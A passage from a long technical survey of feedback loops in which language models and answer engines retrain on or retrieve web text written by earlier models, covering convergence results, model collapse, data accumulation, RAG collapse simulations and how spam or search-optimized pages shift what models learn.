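Nobody seems to have measured ε for the web. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify it in practice and advise reading such theorems as statements about what happens if the response is weak enough. A crawl makes the measurement harder because it is only a sample. When developers work from samples, Perdomo and colleagues' proof requires ε to be below half the original threshold and an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of features. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in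 *Performative Learning Theory*, find that the more strongly people react to a model, the less a sample can guarantee about its performance on the whole population. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

A rough calculation suggests that feedback is likely to be weak where most pages on a subject ignore the model. If the pages that do respond have an ε of 1.2 and make up 10% of the total, the overall sensitivity in the recursion is 0.12 and retraining settles almost at once. The overall sensitivity stays below 1 until the share of responding pages reaches 83%. Most widely discussed subjects are probably far below that share, but a small company's headphones could be above it because few others write about them.

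## What retraining converges to under strong feedback

When most pages on a subject respond to the model, feedback can be too strong for the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues to guarantee anything. Moritz Hardt, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses stronger feedback by assuming more about the data, namely that part of every outcome comes from a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the deployed model. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which is the stable signal, and partly on the prediction, because the platform gives the best positions to videos with high predictions.

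### A signal that outlasts the feedback

Let f* be the stable signal and f(t) the model in round t. Each assigns a number to every item. The average outcome after deployment is

a·f* + b·f(t)

where a is the strength of the signal and b the strength of the model's own influence. The developer fits the next model by minimizing squared error plus a penalty, δ·f², on large predictions. For any single item, the best prediction is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so

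f(t+1) = (a·f* + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges from every starting model if |b| is below 1 + δ, and the limit is

a·f* / (1 + δ − b)

which is a multiple of the stable signal. The developer chooses δ, so a large enough penalty can control feedback of any strength.

Suppose an engine scores three pairs of headphones whose true merits are 9, 6 and 3. The signal has strength 1, the feedback has strength 3, and the first model ranks the headphones in reverse order. If δ is 5, each round halves the distance to the limit.

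| Round | A (merit 9) | B (merit 6) | C (merit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Limit | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the scores after three rounds would be 198, 240 and 282, and C would keep the highest score indefinitely. C starts 6 points ahead of A, and each round feedback triples this lead while the signal subtracts only 6 points from it.

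Developers normally use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its sample. Here the sample is unlimited, so it has no such patterns. The penalty helps by shrinking every prediction, which reduces how much of the model's own output returns in the next round's data. The condition on b agrees with the older theorem, because the penalty raises the loss's curvature γ by a factor of 1 + δ, which raises the threshold γ/L by the same factor. But Hardt also identifies what retraining converges to, and allows the model to change the frequency of each kind of item in any way, provided that none disappears. These changes in frequency don't alter the best prediction for an item, which depends only on the outcomes for that item.

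The same recursion holds for log loss, which language models use, if a·f* + b·f(t) gives the log-odds of an outcome instead of its average.

The recursion can also be used to measure feedback. C's score goes from 9 to 5 to 3, so the second change is half the first. Multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ, which is 6, gives b = 3. Three successive models would be enough to measure b for the web, but only if the signal and the feedback stayed the same between them.

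### Reliable rankings and unreliable scores

The headphones in the example end up with scores of 3, 2 and 1, although their merits are 9, 6 and 3. A penalty of 8 would have given 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The order is right in both cases, but the scores depend on the penalty. A shopper can therefore use them to pick the best pair, but not to find out how many hours the battery lasts.

Hardt shows how to recover the stable point of the original, unpenalized problem from the penalized one. With strong feedback, a developer may not want that point, because it is a negative multiple of the signal when b is above 1. In the example, it is −4.5, −3 and −1.5, which ranks the worst headphones first.

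If only the order of the scores matters, the developer can instead control feedback by normalization, which means rescaling all the scores after each round so that their overall size is 1. The model's contribution then has size b in every round, whereas without normalization it can grow until the signal makes no difference. The signal continues to move the scores in the same direction. Hardt proves that the normalized scores converge to the direction of f* for any positive b, unless the first model is the exact opposite of the signal.

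Strong feedback slows this convergence. If φ is the angle between the model and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(a + b). Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on its quality. The factor is then 0.9, and a model that starts at a right angle to the signal comes within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds. If quality accounted for only 1%, reaching the same angle could take 230 rounds.

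The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Otherwise, each item's score converges to a·f*/(1 + δ − b) with a different b. If a is 1 and δ is 5, headphones with a merit of 6 and no feedback end up with a score of 1, while headphones with a merit of 3 and a feedback of 4 score 1.5. Feedback on the web probably differs between products, since some have many authors who rewrite pages after each model release and others have none.

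Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that Hardt's result depends on this division of the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't. Without such a division, a stable point may not exist. Even when one exists, finding it under strong feedback can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no fast general method is known.

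Their new method avoids the assumption because it concerns a mixture of models, as their earlier guarantee did. It needs far fewer deployments than earlier methods, but the number still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and a language model has billions. They also prove that the loss must be convex, because for some non-convex losses every mixture is unstable. Hardt avoids both problems by analyzing predictions instead of parameters, but has to assume that the developer always finds the best possible predictions.

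### Training on a mixture of stable and model-written text

A language model gives a probability for each possible next word. Suppose that each training set is a mixture. A share 1 − λ is stable text with word probabilities P*, and the remaining share λ is text written by the current model, whose probabilities are P(t). A model that minimizes log loss on unlimited text reproduces the probabilities in that text exactly, so

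P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t)

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P(t+1) − P* = λ(P(t) − P*)

Each round multiplies the error by λ. This is the earlier recursion with a = 1 − λ and b = λ. Because the two shares sum to 1, feedback can never exceed 1 and the developer needs no penalty. The limit is P* rather than a multiple of it, so in this case the model recovers the probabilities as well as their order.

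Suppose that stable text gives the battery life of some headphones as 20 hours in 70% of mentions, while the first model gives that figure in 40%. If 10% of each training set is fresh, the share rises to 43% in the next model, 45.7% in the one after that, and 67% in the twenty-third. So it takes 22 rounds of retraining to reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

The error still goes to zero if the fresh share shrinks over time, as long as the shares of all rounds add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half the original. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) found that the same condition is sufficient for a simple word-prediction model trained on finite samples, if the training sets grow fast enough.

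Hardt's language-model results assume unlimited samples and a perfect fit, under which a model trained only on its own output would never change. Real models do change, because a finite sample misses rare words. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text and its own output. With no real text after the start, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10% real text, its output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting unseen Wikipedia text. This supports the claim that a small share of fresh text can be enough, though each round continued from the previous model instead of training a new one from scratch.

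### Keeping all the old text

Developers often add new crawls to old ones instead of replacing them. Hardt analyzes a pool that keeps everything. In each round, the developer adds r units of fresh text and g units written by the current model, and trains the next model on the whole pool, which then has N(t+1) units. Since the current model already matches the pool, its output leaves the pool's word probabilities unchanged. Only the fresh text moves them:

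P(t+1) − P* = (1 − r/N(t+1)) × (P(t) − P*)

If the additions stay the same size while the pool grows, each round of fresh text removes a smaller share of the remaining error. Suppose that 10% of the additions are fresh and the original pool is as large as one round's additions. The first round removes 5% of the error, the tenth removes 0.9% of what is left, and the hundredth removes 0.1%.

Over many rounds, the error falls in proportion to t^(−s), where t is the number of rounds and s = r/(r + g) is the fresh share of the additions. If s is 0.1, reducing the error tenfold takes on the order of 10 billion rounds, since t^0.1 must equal 10.

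| Fresh share of new text | Rounds for a tenfold reduction, old text discarded | Rounds for a tenfold reduction, all text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | Of the order of 10 billion |
| 50% | 4 | Of the order of 100 |
| 76% | 2 | Of the order of 20 |

The last row covers the case where 24% of the training text is model-written, which matches Visokay and colleagues' estimate of the share of web pages that contain AI-written text. Wang and colleagues proved that with finite samples, the error also falls at least as fast as this power law, unless the model learns more slowly than that from clean data.

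No developer will run 10 billion rounds, but this matters less when the pool starts with decades of human writing, because there is little error to remove. The calculation also assumes that every round adds the same amount of text. If each round doubled the pool instead, and 10% of the added text were fresh, each round's fresh text would make up 5% of the pool, and a tenfold reduction in error would take 45 rounds. Developers who keep only the latest version of each page, as the *Olmo 3* team did with near-copies, fall somewhere between the two columns of the table.

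Still, the result limits when Farina and Perdomo's earlier guarantee is a reason to keep old crawls. The guarantee is valuable if the web would otherwise swing back and forth, but Hardt's mixture doesn't swing, so old text there only delays the correction of errors.

### Spam can be a stable signal

Hardt describes the stable text as high-quality real data, but the proof requires only that the text doesn't depend on the model. A spam campaign that repeats the same claim every year, regardless of what the current model outputs, meets that requirement.

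The effect follows from a calculation with Hardt's model. Suppose that a fixed share m of the fresh text is manipulated and has word probabilities M, while the rest still has P*. The fresh text as a whole then has the probabilities (1 − m)P* + mM. Putting this in place of P* in the recursion gives a limit of

(1 − m)P* + mM

The model-written share λ affects how quickly the models converge, but not what they converge to. Wang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for finite samples and a data pool that keeps everything. If fresh data have a constant bias, the models converge to the biased distribution at the same rate as they would converge to the true one without the bias.

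Suppose a training set is 90% model-written and 10% fresh, and a fifth of the fresh pages state that the headphones last 40 hours, a claim that appears on no honest page. These pages make up 2% of the training set, and the first model trained on them gives "40 hours" a probability of 2%. Later models also learn from the output of earlier ones, so the probability rises to 10% after seven rounds and 18% after 22, approaching 20%. If the developer keeps all the old text, the probability is only about 5% after 22 rounds. The share of spam in one training set can therefore be a poor guide to its eventual influence, which is ten times as large in this case.

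If the maker of an obscure product writes most of the fresh text about it, m could be close to 1 and the limit close to what the maker writes.

Spam that doesn't respond to the model can make retraining more stable. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study data of which a fixed share doesn't respond to the model. They find that this share weakens the feedback in proportion to its size, which speeds up convergence. They note that an earlier study by Zhu and colleagues found the same speed-up when the fixed share came from people who coordinated their behavior.

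This calculation covers only spam that does not depend on the model. Manipulators who build on the current model's output are part of the feedback, so they need a separate analysis.

The mixture formula also assumes that a model samples from its probabilities, so one that gives "40 hours" a probability of 20% writes it one time in five. But an answer engine asked for a battery life will often just pick the most likely figure. Suppose that it always does, that 90% of the training text is model-written, and that every fresh page correctly gives 20 hours. If the first model gives "40 hours" a probability of 60%, it always writes 40, and the next model's probability rises to 90% and stays there. If the first model gives "40 hours" a probability of 40%, the error disappears in one round.

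This example falls outside Hardt's assumptions because the output jumps when the probability crosses one half. It shows that a stable signal isn't always enough to correct a model. When most of the training text repeats the model's most probable answer, the first model can determine the outcome of retraining.

### When human writing changes too

Bakshi and Chakraborty warn that the output of language models might also influence how people write, so that human and machine language change together.

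Hardt shows that even when the signal changes over time, the influence of the first model fades if feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty in every round. When the signal settles, the models settle too, and when it repeats in a cycle, they end up in a matching cycle. If it keeps moving, they follow it without reaching a stable point. In the mixture with 10% fresh text, if a word's frequency in human writing rose steadily, its frequency in the model would end up ten rounds behind. Lee and Zrnic ran simulations with credit data in which part of the data did not depend on the model. Keeping that part large made retraining track the stable point more closely when the part was fixed, but less closely when it jumped at random each round.

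These results assume that the signal moves independently of the model. If people start to write like models, the signal becomes part of the feedback, and the outcome depends on whether people keep habits of their own, as two hypothetical cases show.

In the first case, people take half their wording from the current model and half from their own unchanging habits. If 90% of the training text is already model-written, this raises the model's influence to 95%. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 45 rounds instead of 22, but the limit is still P*.

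In the second case, borrowing changes people's writing habits themselves. Each round, human writing moves a tenth of the way towards the model and doesn't move back, and retraining moves the model a tenth of the way towards human writing. Suppose that people use the word "delve" once per 100,000 words and the first model uses it five times. After one round, the figures are 1.4 for people and 4.6 for the model, and they eventually meet at 3. Retraining converges, but how often people end up using the word depends on the first model. If human writing moved only a hundredth of the way each round and the model still moved a tenth, the two would meet at about 1.4.

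There is some evidence of such borrowing in speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in these recordings after its release. The researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT by comparing it with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds that unscripted spoken English has moved moderately and selectively towards the vocabulary of language models, but some of the words may have been spreading already.

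The drift is harder to detect in writing. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) compared research abstracts that people wrote in 2020 with abstracts from 2025 that a detector confidently classed as human. Changes in topic outweighed any change in style. However, a detector is likely to reject human abstracts that sound like a model, so this comparison may miss the authors whose style has changed most.

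Some borrowing also reverses. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) cites Geng and Trotta's finding that "delve" and several similar words rose sharply in scientific writing and then declined. Authors may have begun to avoid words that readers associate with ChatGPT, but changes in prompts or in the models could also explain the decline. If avoidance is the reason, feedback on those words is negative, and the models in Hardt's recursion would overshoot in alternating directions as they converge.

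Reliance on language models could make people worse at producing knowledge, as well as changing their style. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small mathematical model in which human cognition, data quality and language model capability affect one another. Depending on the strength of these effects, all three can improve together, remain in a fragile balance or decline together.

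All the measurements concern vocabulary, and facts may behave differently. When a shop owner has a model polish a product page, the style comes from the model but the battery life may come from a test, so the model-written share is high for style and low for facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, which sorts all text into real and synthetic, doesn't fit such pages. Unlike a habit of speech, a fact about a product can be restored by testing, since anyone can test a battery again and publish the result. Product facts therefore also resemble the first invented case more than the second.

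## How the loop loses diversity

The loss of diversity known as model collapse begins because each training set is finite, so it leaves out some of what the previous model could have written. These omissions add up from model to model.

### What a sample leaves out

Suppose that 1% of the pages about a pair of headphones mention that the hinge cracks in cold weather. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 100 new pages, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the 100 pages mentions the hinge is 0.99^100, or 37%. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about the fault or write about it.

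If any pages mention the hinge, there may be two or three, so the share can rise as well as fall. On average it stays at 1%. But once the share reaches zero it stays there, and a small share reaches zero easily. The chance that the hinge has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and over 80% after ten. A neural network gives every sentence some probability, but a claim with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 100 pages.

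If nothing interrupts the process, every page ends up making the same claims. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of rounds this takes is proportional to the sample size times the entropy, or variety, of the original data. Since the public web holds about a quadrillion tokens, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. That calculation treats the web as one sample. For an obscure product, the relevant sample is the pages about it, which may number a hundred or fewer. Rare claims also disappear long before the process ends.

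Fresh pages can restore a lost claim. If ten of every 100 pages are fresh, each new batch has about a 10% chance of including a fresh page about the hinge, so the fault disappears from some models and returns in later ones. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies this kind of training, with fixed quotas of fresh data and model output, and estimates the chance that a rare case is lost within a given number of rounds.

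### A bell curve that narrows

The loss is easiest to calculate for numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². Suppose a model fits such a curve to n samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the samples' average, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from it. Samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, and the difference comes to σ²/n on average. The expected fitted variance is therefore

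σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

If each model trains only on 100 samples from the previous one, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, and about 37% of it is left after 100 rounds.

That average understates the typical loss, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull it up. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance is left. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36%.

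The mean also drifts, because each fitted mean misses the previous one by a small random amount and the next model starts from the new position. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically off by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. On average, the variance that the curve loses equals the squared error that its mean gains. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that this equality also holds when developers keep old samples and add fresh ones.

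### What changes when developers keep old data

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a preprint in 2023 and a paper in *Nature* in 2024. They proved that a Gaussian repeatedly refitted to its own samples moves further and further from the original distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues later pointed out that the drifting mean causes this, although the shrinking variance gets more attention. Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

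Most of these early experiments discarded all existing data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that this is unrealistic, because new text on the web is added to the old text instead of replacing it. In the linear models they studied, squared error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each dataset replaced the last, but stayed below a fairly small constant when the data accumulated.

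The Gaussian case shows why. Suppose a developer starts with 100 real samples, adds 100 from the current model each round and keeps them all. The new samples make up half of the second training set, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. The squared error they add to the mean shrinks with the square of these shares, so relative to the first model's error, the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

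The expected squared error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, even if the developer never adds another real sample.

| Models trained | Variance left, old data discarded | Variance left, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Turgeman and Tirer proved a more general limit. The expected loss of variance is at most 2/n, where n is the number of real samples at the start, no matter how many model-written samples the developer adds in each round. With 100 real samples, at least 98% of the variance is expected to remain. But Bakshi and Chakraborty found that without fresh information, a simple word-prediction model still gets worse over the rounds, even if it keeps all its data.

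Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied models that train on real data mixed with the latest model's output. They proved that retraining is stable if the first model is accurate enough and the real share is large enough. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet them doesn't make collapse inevitable. The proof also assumes that each model starts training from its predecessor's parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues believe no leading developer does this.

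### Does keeping old data prevent collapse or only delay it?

Researchers still disagree about whether the loop causes collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, unlimited growth in error, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

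Some of the more alarming claims also concern different situations. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and generally irreversible. The first claim is compatible with the results on accumulation, where the original data stays in the training set. The second can hold only if nobody adds fresh data, because in Hardt's mixture model a fixed share of fresh text corrects any initial error. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof does not involve a feedback loop, however. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) explain in *When Models Don't Collapse* that it mixes real data with data labelled by a different, faulty model. More data cannot dilute the error if the faulty share stays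 constant, and the same is true of persistent spam.

Other disagreements are about when collapse happens. Barzilai and Shamir studied maximum-likelihood models that start with n real samples and add n of their own in each round. Under certain conditions, including that the model's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, the models stay close to the true distribution even as the real share of the data approaches zero. For this, n needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. Without such conditions, collapse can be very fast. They constructed a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though its training set still includes the original data.

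The guarantees also assume that a model's output is a fair sample of what it has learned. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that common ways of generating text favor probable wording, so even a perfect model would produce too much typical text and too little rare text. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

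Suppose instead that each model's output in the Gaussian example has 10% less variance than the model itself, and that samples are so large that chance has no effect. If the developer discards old data, 35% of the variance is left after ten rounds. If the developer keeps everything, 66% is left after 100 models and half after about 1,500, but the decline never stops, so keeping old data only delays collapse for this kind of error.

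Fresh text stops the decline without restoring all the variety. If a share s of each round's new text is fresh, the variance settles at

s / (1 − 0.9(1 − s))

of its original value. That is 53% for a fresh share of 10% and 97% for a fresh share of 76%. Keeping old text doesn't change these limits, but it makes the models approach them more slowly.

Filters can narrow the data in the same way. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that collapse accelerates when developers select synthetic data by comparing it with an incomplete set of real examples. This selection removes rare cases that the examples lack. The quality classifiers that developers use on web text could also remove unusual pages.

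A model's output can lose diversity even when its variance barely changes. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of image generators, the first on up to 32,768 real pictures and each later one on its predecessor's output. The early models produced new images, but within several rounds the models could only copy their training images. The images bunched into many tight clusters, while their overall spread stayed fairly stable. Larger starting sets delayed the change. Most of these tests discarded old data, so web text may not lose diversity at the same speed.

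Language models have been tested under more realistic conditions, but only for a few rounds. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues added new human text in each of six stages and had the current model rewrite everything from earlier stages, so the human share of the data fell from 100% to about 15%. With fewer than six stages, they could not reliably observe collapse. When training ignored words the model already predicted with high confidence, the models tolerated over 2.3 times as much synthetic data. This suggests that overconfident output contributed to collapse.

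Schaeffer and colleagues expect accumulating data to prevent a catastrophic rise in error, but they still expect models to lose some rare data. They say nobody knows how much or how fast. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that only communities that can afford to collect more text can counter collapse that way, and that reintroducing enough of a language gets harder as collapse worsens. Speakers of languages with little text online may therefore lose the most.

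### Why old data both help and hinder

Hardt's finding that old text greatly slows the correction of errors is compatible with the case for keeping it, because the two results concern different errors. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* assumes unlimited samples, so the only error is the one in the first model. In the Gaussian example, the first model is nearly right and chance adds new errors in every round. Keeping old data gives each new batch less weight, so an unlucky batch does less harm, but new data also corrects old errors more slowly.

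Suppose that each round brings 100 new pages, ten of them fresh, and that the original 100 pages overstate the average battery life by two hours. The table shows the model's two errors after 22 rounds.

| | Old pages discarded | All pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement inherited from the first model | 0.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Random error, expressed as the number of real pages that would give the same error | About 20 | About 100 |

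Discarding old pages corrects the initial mistake but leaves the model about as imprecise as one trained on 20 real pages. Keeping them preserves the precision of the original 100 pages, but also most of their mistake. The better choice depends on how good the original pages were.

Both errors disappear over an unlimited number of rounds if the developer keeps everything and continues to add enough fresh text. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the fitted Gaussian converges to the true one if and only if the fresh pages' share of the whole pool in each round, summed over all rounds, is infinite. Hardt's condition for correcting an initial error is the same. Convergence can be very slow when most new data are model-written. But if less than half of each batch is model-written, the error in the mean shrinks about as fast as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Visokay and colleagues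 estimate that 24% of web pages contain AI-written text. If the share of training text is similar, the error in the mean would shrink at this faster rate.

### Answers that narrow without retraining

If people publish an answer engine's answers as articles, the engine can retrieve them long before a developer trains on them. The engine also uses far fewer documents than a training run does, so chance omissions matter more. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* without retraining the models. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical term for what an answer engine does. Druck and Smith both work at Graphite, the marketing firm that counted AI-written articles.

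They used 1,019 questions, such as which Twitch streamers are the best, and started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered the question ten times, then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which went into the source material for the next round. In the first design, ten articles replaced all the sources each round. In the second, one article replaced one original source each round. In the third, one article each round joined a pool with the original pages, and a search picked the ten most relevant passages from the pool.

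Druck and Smith counted a question about named things, such as products or people, as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. They counted any other question as collapsed when another model judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. By these standards, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table combines both types of question.

| Design | Model | Simulations | Collapsed in the first round | Collapsed at the end |
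|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources replaced | GPT-5.2 Chat | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| One source replaced per round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 158 | 9% | 91% |
| One source replaced per round | Gemini 3 Pro | 105 | 5% | 75% |
| One source replaced per round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 105 | 6% | 94% |
| Search pool | GPT-5.2 Chat | 158 | 13% | 77% |
| Search pool | GPT-5.2 | 844 | 7% | 75% |

About 8% of the simulations met the standard for collapse in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles, so not every collapse at the end was due to feedback. But in a control without the model's articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling. The search pool is the most realistic design, and about three quarters of its simulations collapsed even though the original pages stayed available.

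Chance partly decided which names survived. Nine runs of the question about streamers ended with different sets of names. In one run, a streamer named in half of the first answers appeared in every answer by the fifth round, while another who had appeared often was gone. Even names that appeared in every initial answer dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. Questions whose first answers named more things were somewhat less likely to collapse.

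When the researchers replaced all the sources, most questions had collapsed within ten rounds, faster than chance alone would predict. If answers named things as often as their sources did, a name in five of ten sources would take about 14 rounds on average to reach all of them or none. One reason for the faster collapse is that the models overrepresented common names. A name in about half of the sources appeared in nearly as many answers as it ever would, so common names spread faster than by chance.

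### Models cite their own articles more

The other reason is that models relied heavily on articles they had written themselves. After one such article had replaced an original source, the models cited 38.9% of their own articles, compared with 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% of those it classed as human. At that point, 22.8% of the questions about named things had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when the model had written every source.

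The models' articles were better suited to the task because each answered the exact question. Druck and Smith therefore compared only sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance. The models still cited their own articles 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%. After adjusting for eight quality scores, the citation rate was 26 percentage points higher for articles the citing model had written itself, and AI authorship otherwise made no difference.

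This could be because the model prefers familiar wording, or because the article contains the answer the model would have given anyway. Druck and Smith could not separate the two. Testing text from a rival model would help, as would testing an article in the model's style that gives a different answer. There is some evidence of familiarity from training. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama model gave much higher probabilities to words in its own output than to words in unseen text, while the model showed no such gap before fine-tuning.

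It is unclear how often answer engines retrieve their own output. For the questions in the study, a detector classed 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-written, and 42.7% in June. But the detector could not identify which model wrote them or whether they repeated one of ChatGPT's answers. The simulations show what can happen when the model is the only active publisher. They added no new human pages, which on the real web would compete with the model's articles and bring in new names. The articles were also not adapted to win citations, since the model was prompted only to write a longer version of its answer.

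### When optimized pages fill the search results

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested pages that count as adapted. The researchers, from the search company NAVER, took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. They then had GPT-5-nano write 20 more articles per question by combining material from the originals, telling it to act as a search optimization specialist and include keywords that would help the article rank. They added one article at a time and recorded how many reached the top ten when either a keyword search or a language model ranked the pages.

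| Optimized articles in the pool | In the top ten, keyword ranking | In the top ten, model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

The optimized articles therefore got moderately more than their share of places. Answer accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with keyword ranking and from 68.4% to 70.2% with model ranking. The new articles were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%), which may help explain why they ranked well. Yu and colleagues warn that stable accuracy can hide a severe loss of source diversity, which is plausible because every new article recombined the same ten pages. But they measured the share of AI-written sources, not how much the sources or answers differed from one another.

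In a second test, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles and replaced facts in them with plausible errors, as a manipulator might. With keyword ranking, these articles made up 24% of the top ten results when they were half of the pool and 19% when they were two thirds. With model ranking, their share stayed below 0.1%. The answers almost never cited them under either ranking method. GPT-5-nano also did the ranking and answering, so any preference for its own text was too weak to offset the articles' obvious disadvantages. The answers did not feed back into the pool in either test, so the study covers the step from adapted pages to search results but not repeated rounds of the loop.

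### Models that read one another

Several companies run answer engines, so different models might preserve different views. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The collection of posts they read started with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies, roughly balanced between positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the collection, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's future, and added one of them to the collection. By the end, the models had written about 90% of the posts.

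The researchers measured how far apart the three models' average answers were in meaning, and the combined distance fell from over 20 to about 5. In the first round, one model wrote about Bitcoin's price, another about companies adopting it, and the third about regulation and new kinds of digital money. By the last round, all three gave almost the same sentence about growing adoption, regulation and volatility. Each model's 40 answers had also become nearly identical to one another.

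Part of the convergence may come from the experiment's design. The models read about ten posts at the start and 100 at the end, and two random halves of a large collection resemble each other more than two halves of a small one. A control with only human posts would have shown how much of the convergence this explains. Wang, Pang and colleagues also outline a proof that the models come to agree in a simplified system where each model is a mixture of Gaussians, but they could agree on a mixture that is still varied. As in *RAG Collapse*, AI wrote the posts in the experiment, and nobody adapted them to influence a model.

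The sources that models draw on may matter more than the number of models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can train entirely on another's text without collapsing if that text comes from a model with only stable sources. But a model with no stable source collapses, and so does every model its output reaches, directly or through others. If retrieval works similarly, adding answer engines would not protect diversity unless people kept publishing independent pages for them to retrieve. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) examines who produces fresh data, what it costs them, and whether systems built on their work leave them a reason to continue.

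## When manipulators gain a lasting advantage

In Druck and Smith's simulations, chance partly determined which names survived. A name or claim can also survive because people, search engines or filters keep selecting it, and its share then grows consistently. Manipulators can exploit this by influencing the selection or supplying the text.

### When people choose what the next model learns

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied image generators that learn from their own selected output. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of their favorite. A public dataset called JourneyDB consists of the enlarged pictures. In the paper's model, a person sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to R = e^r, where the reward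 r measures how much people like the output. The next model trains on the picks. If K is very large, this gives

next probability of an output = current probability × R / (average R)

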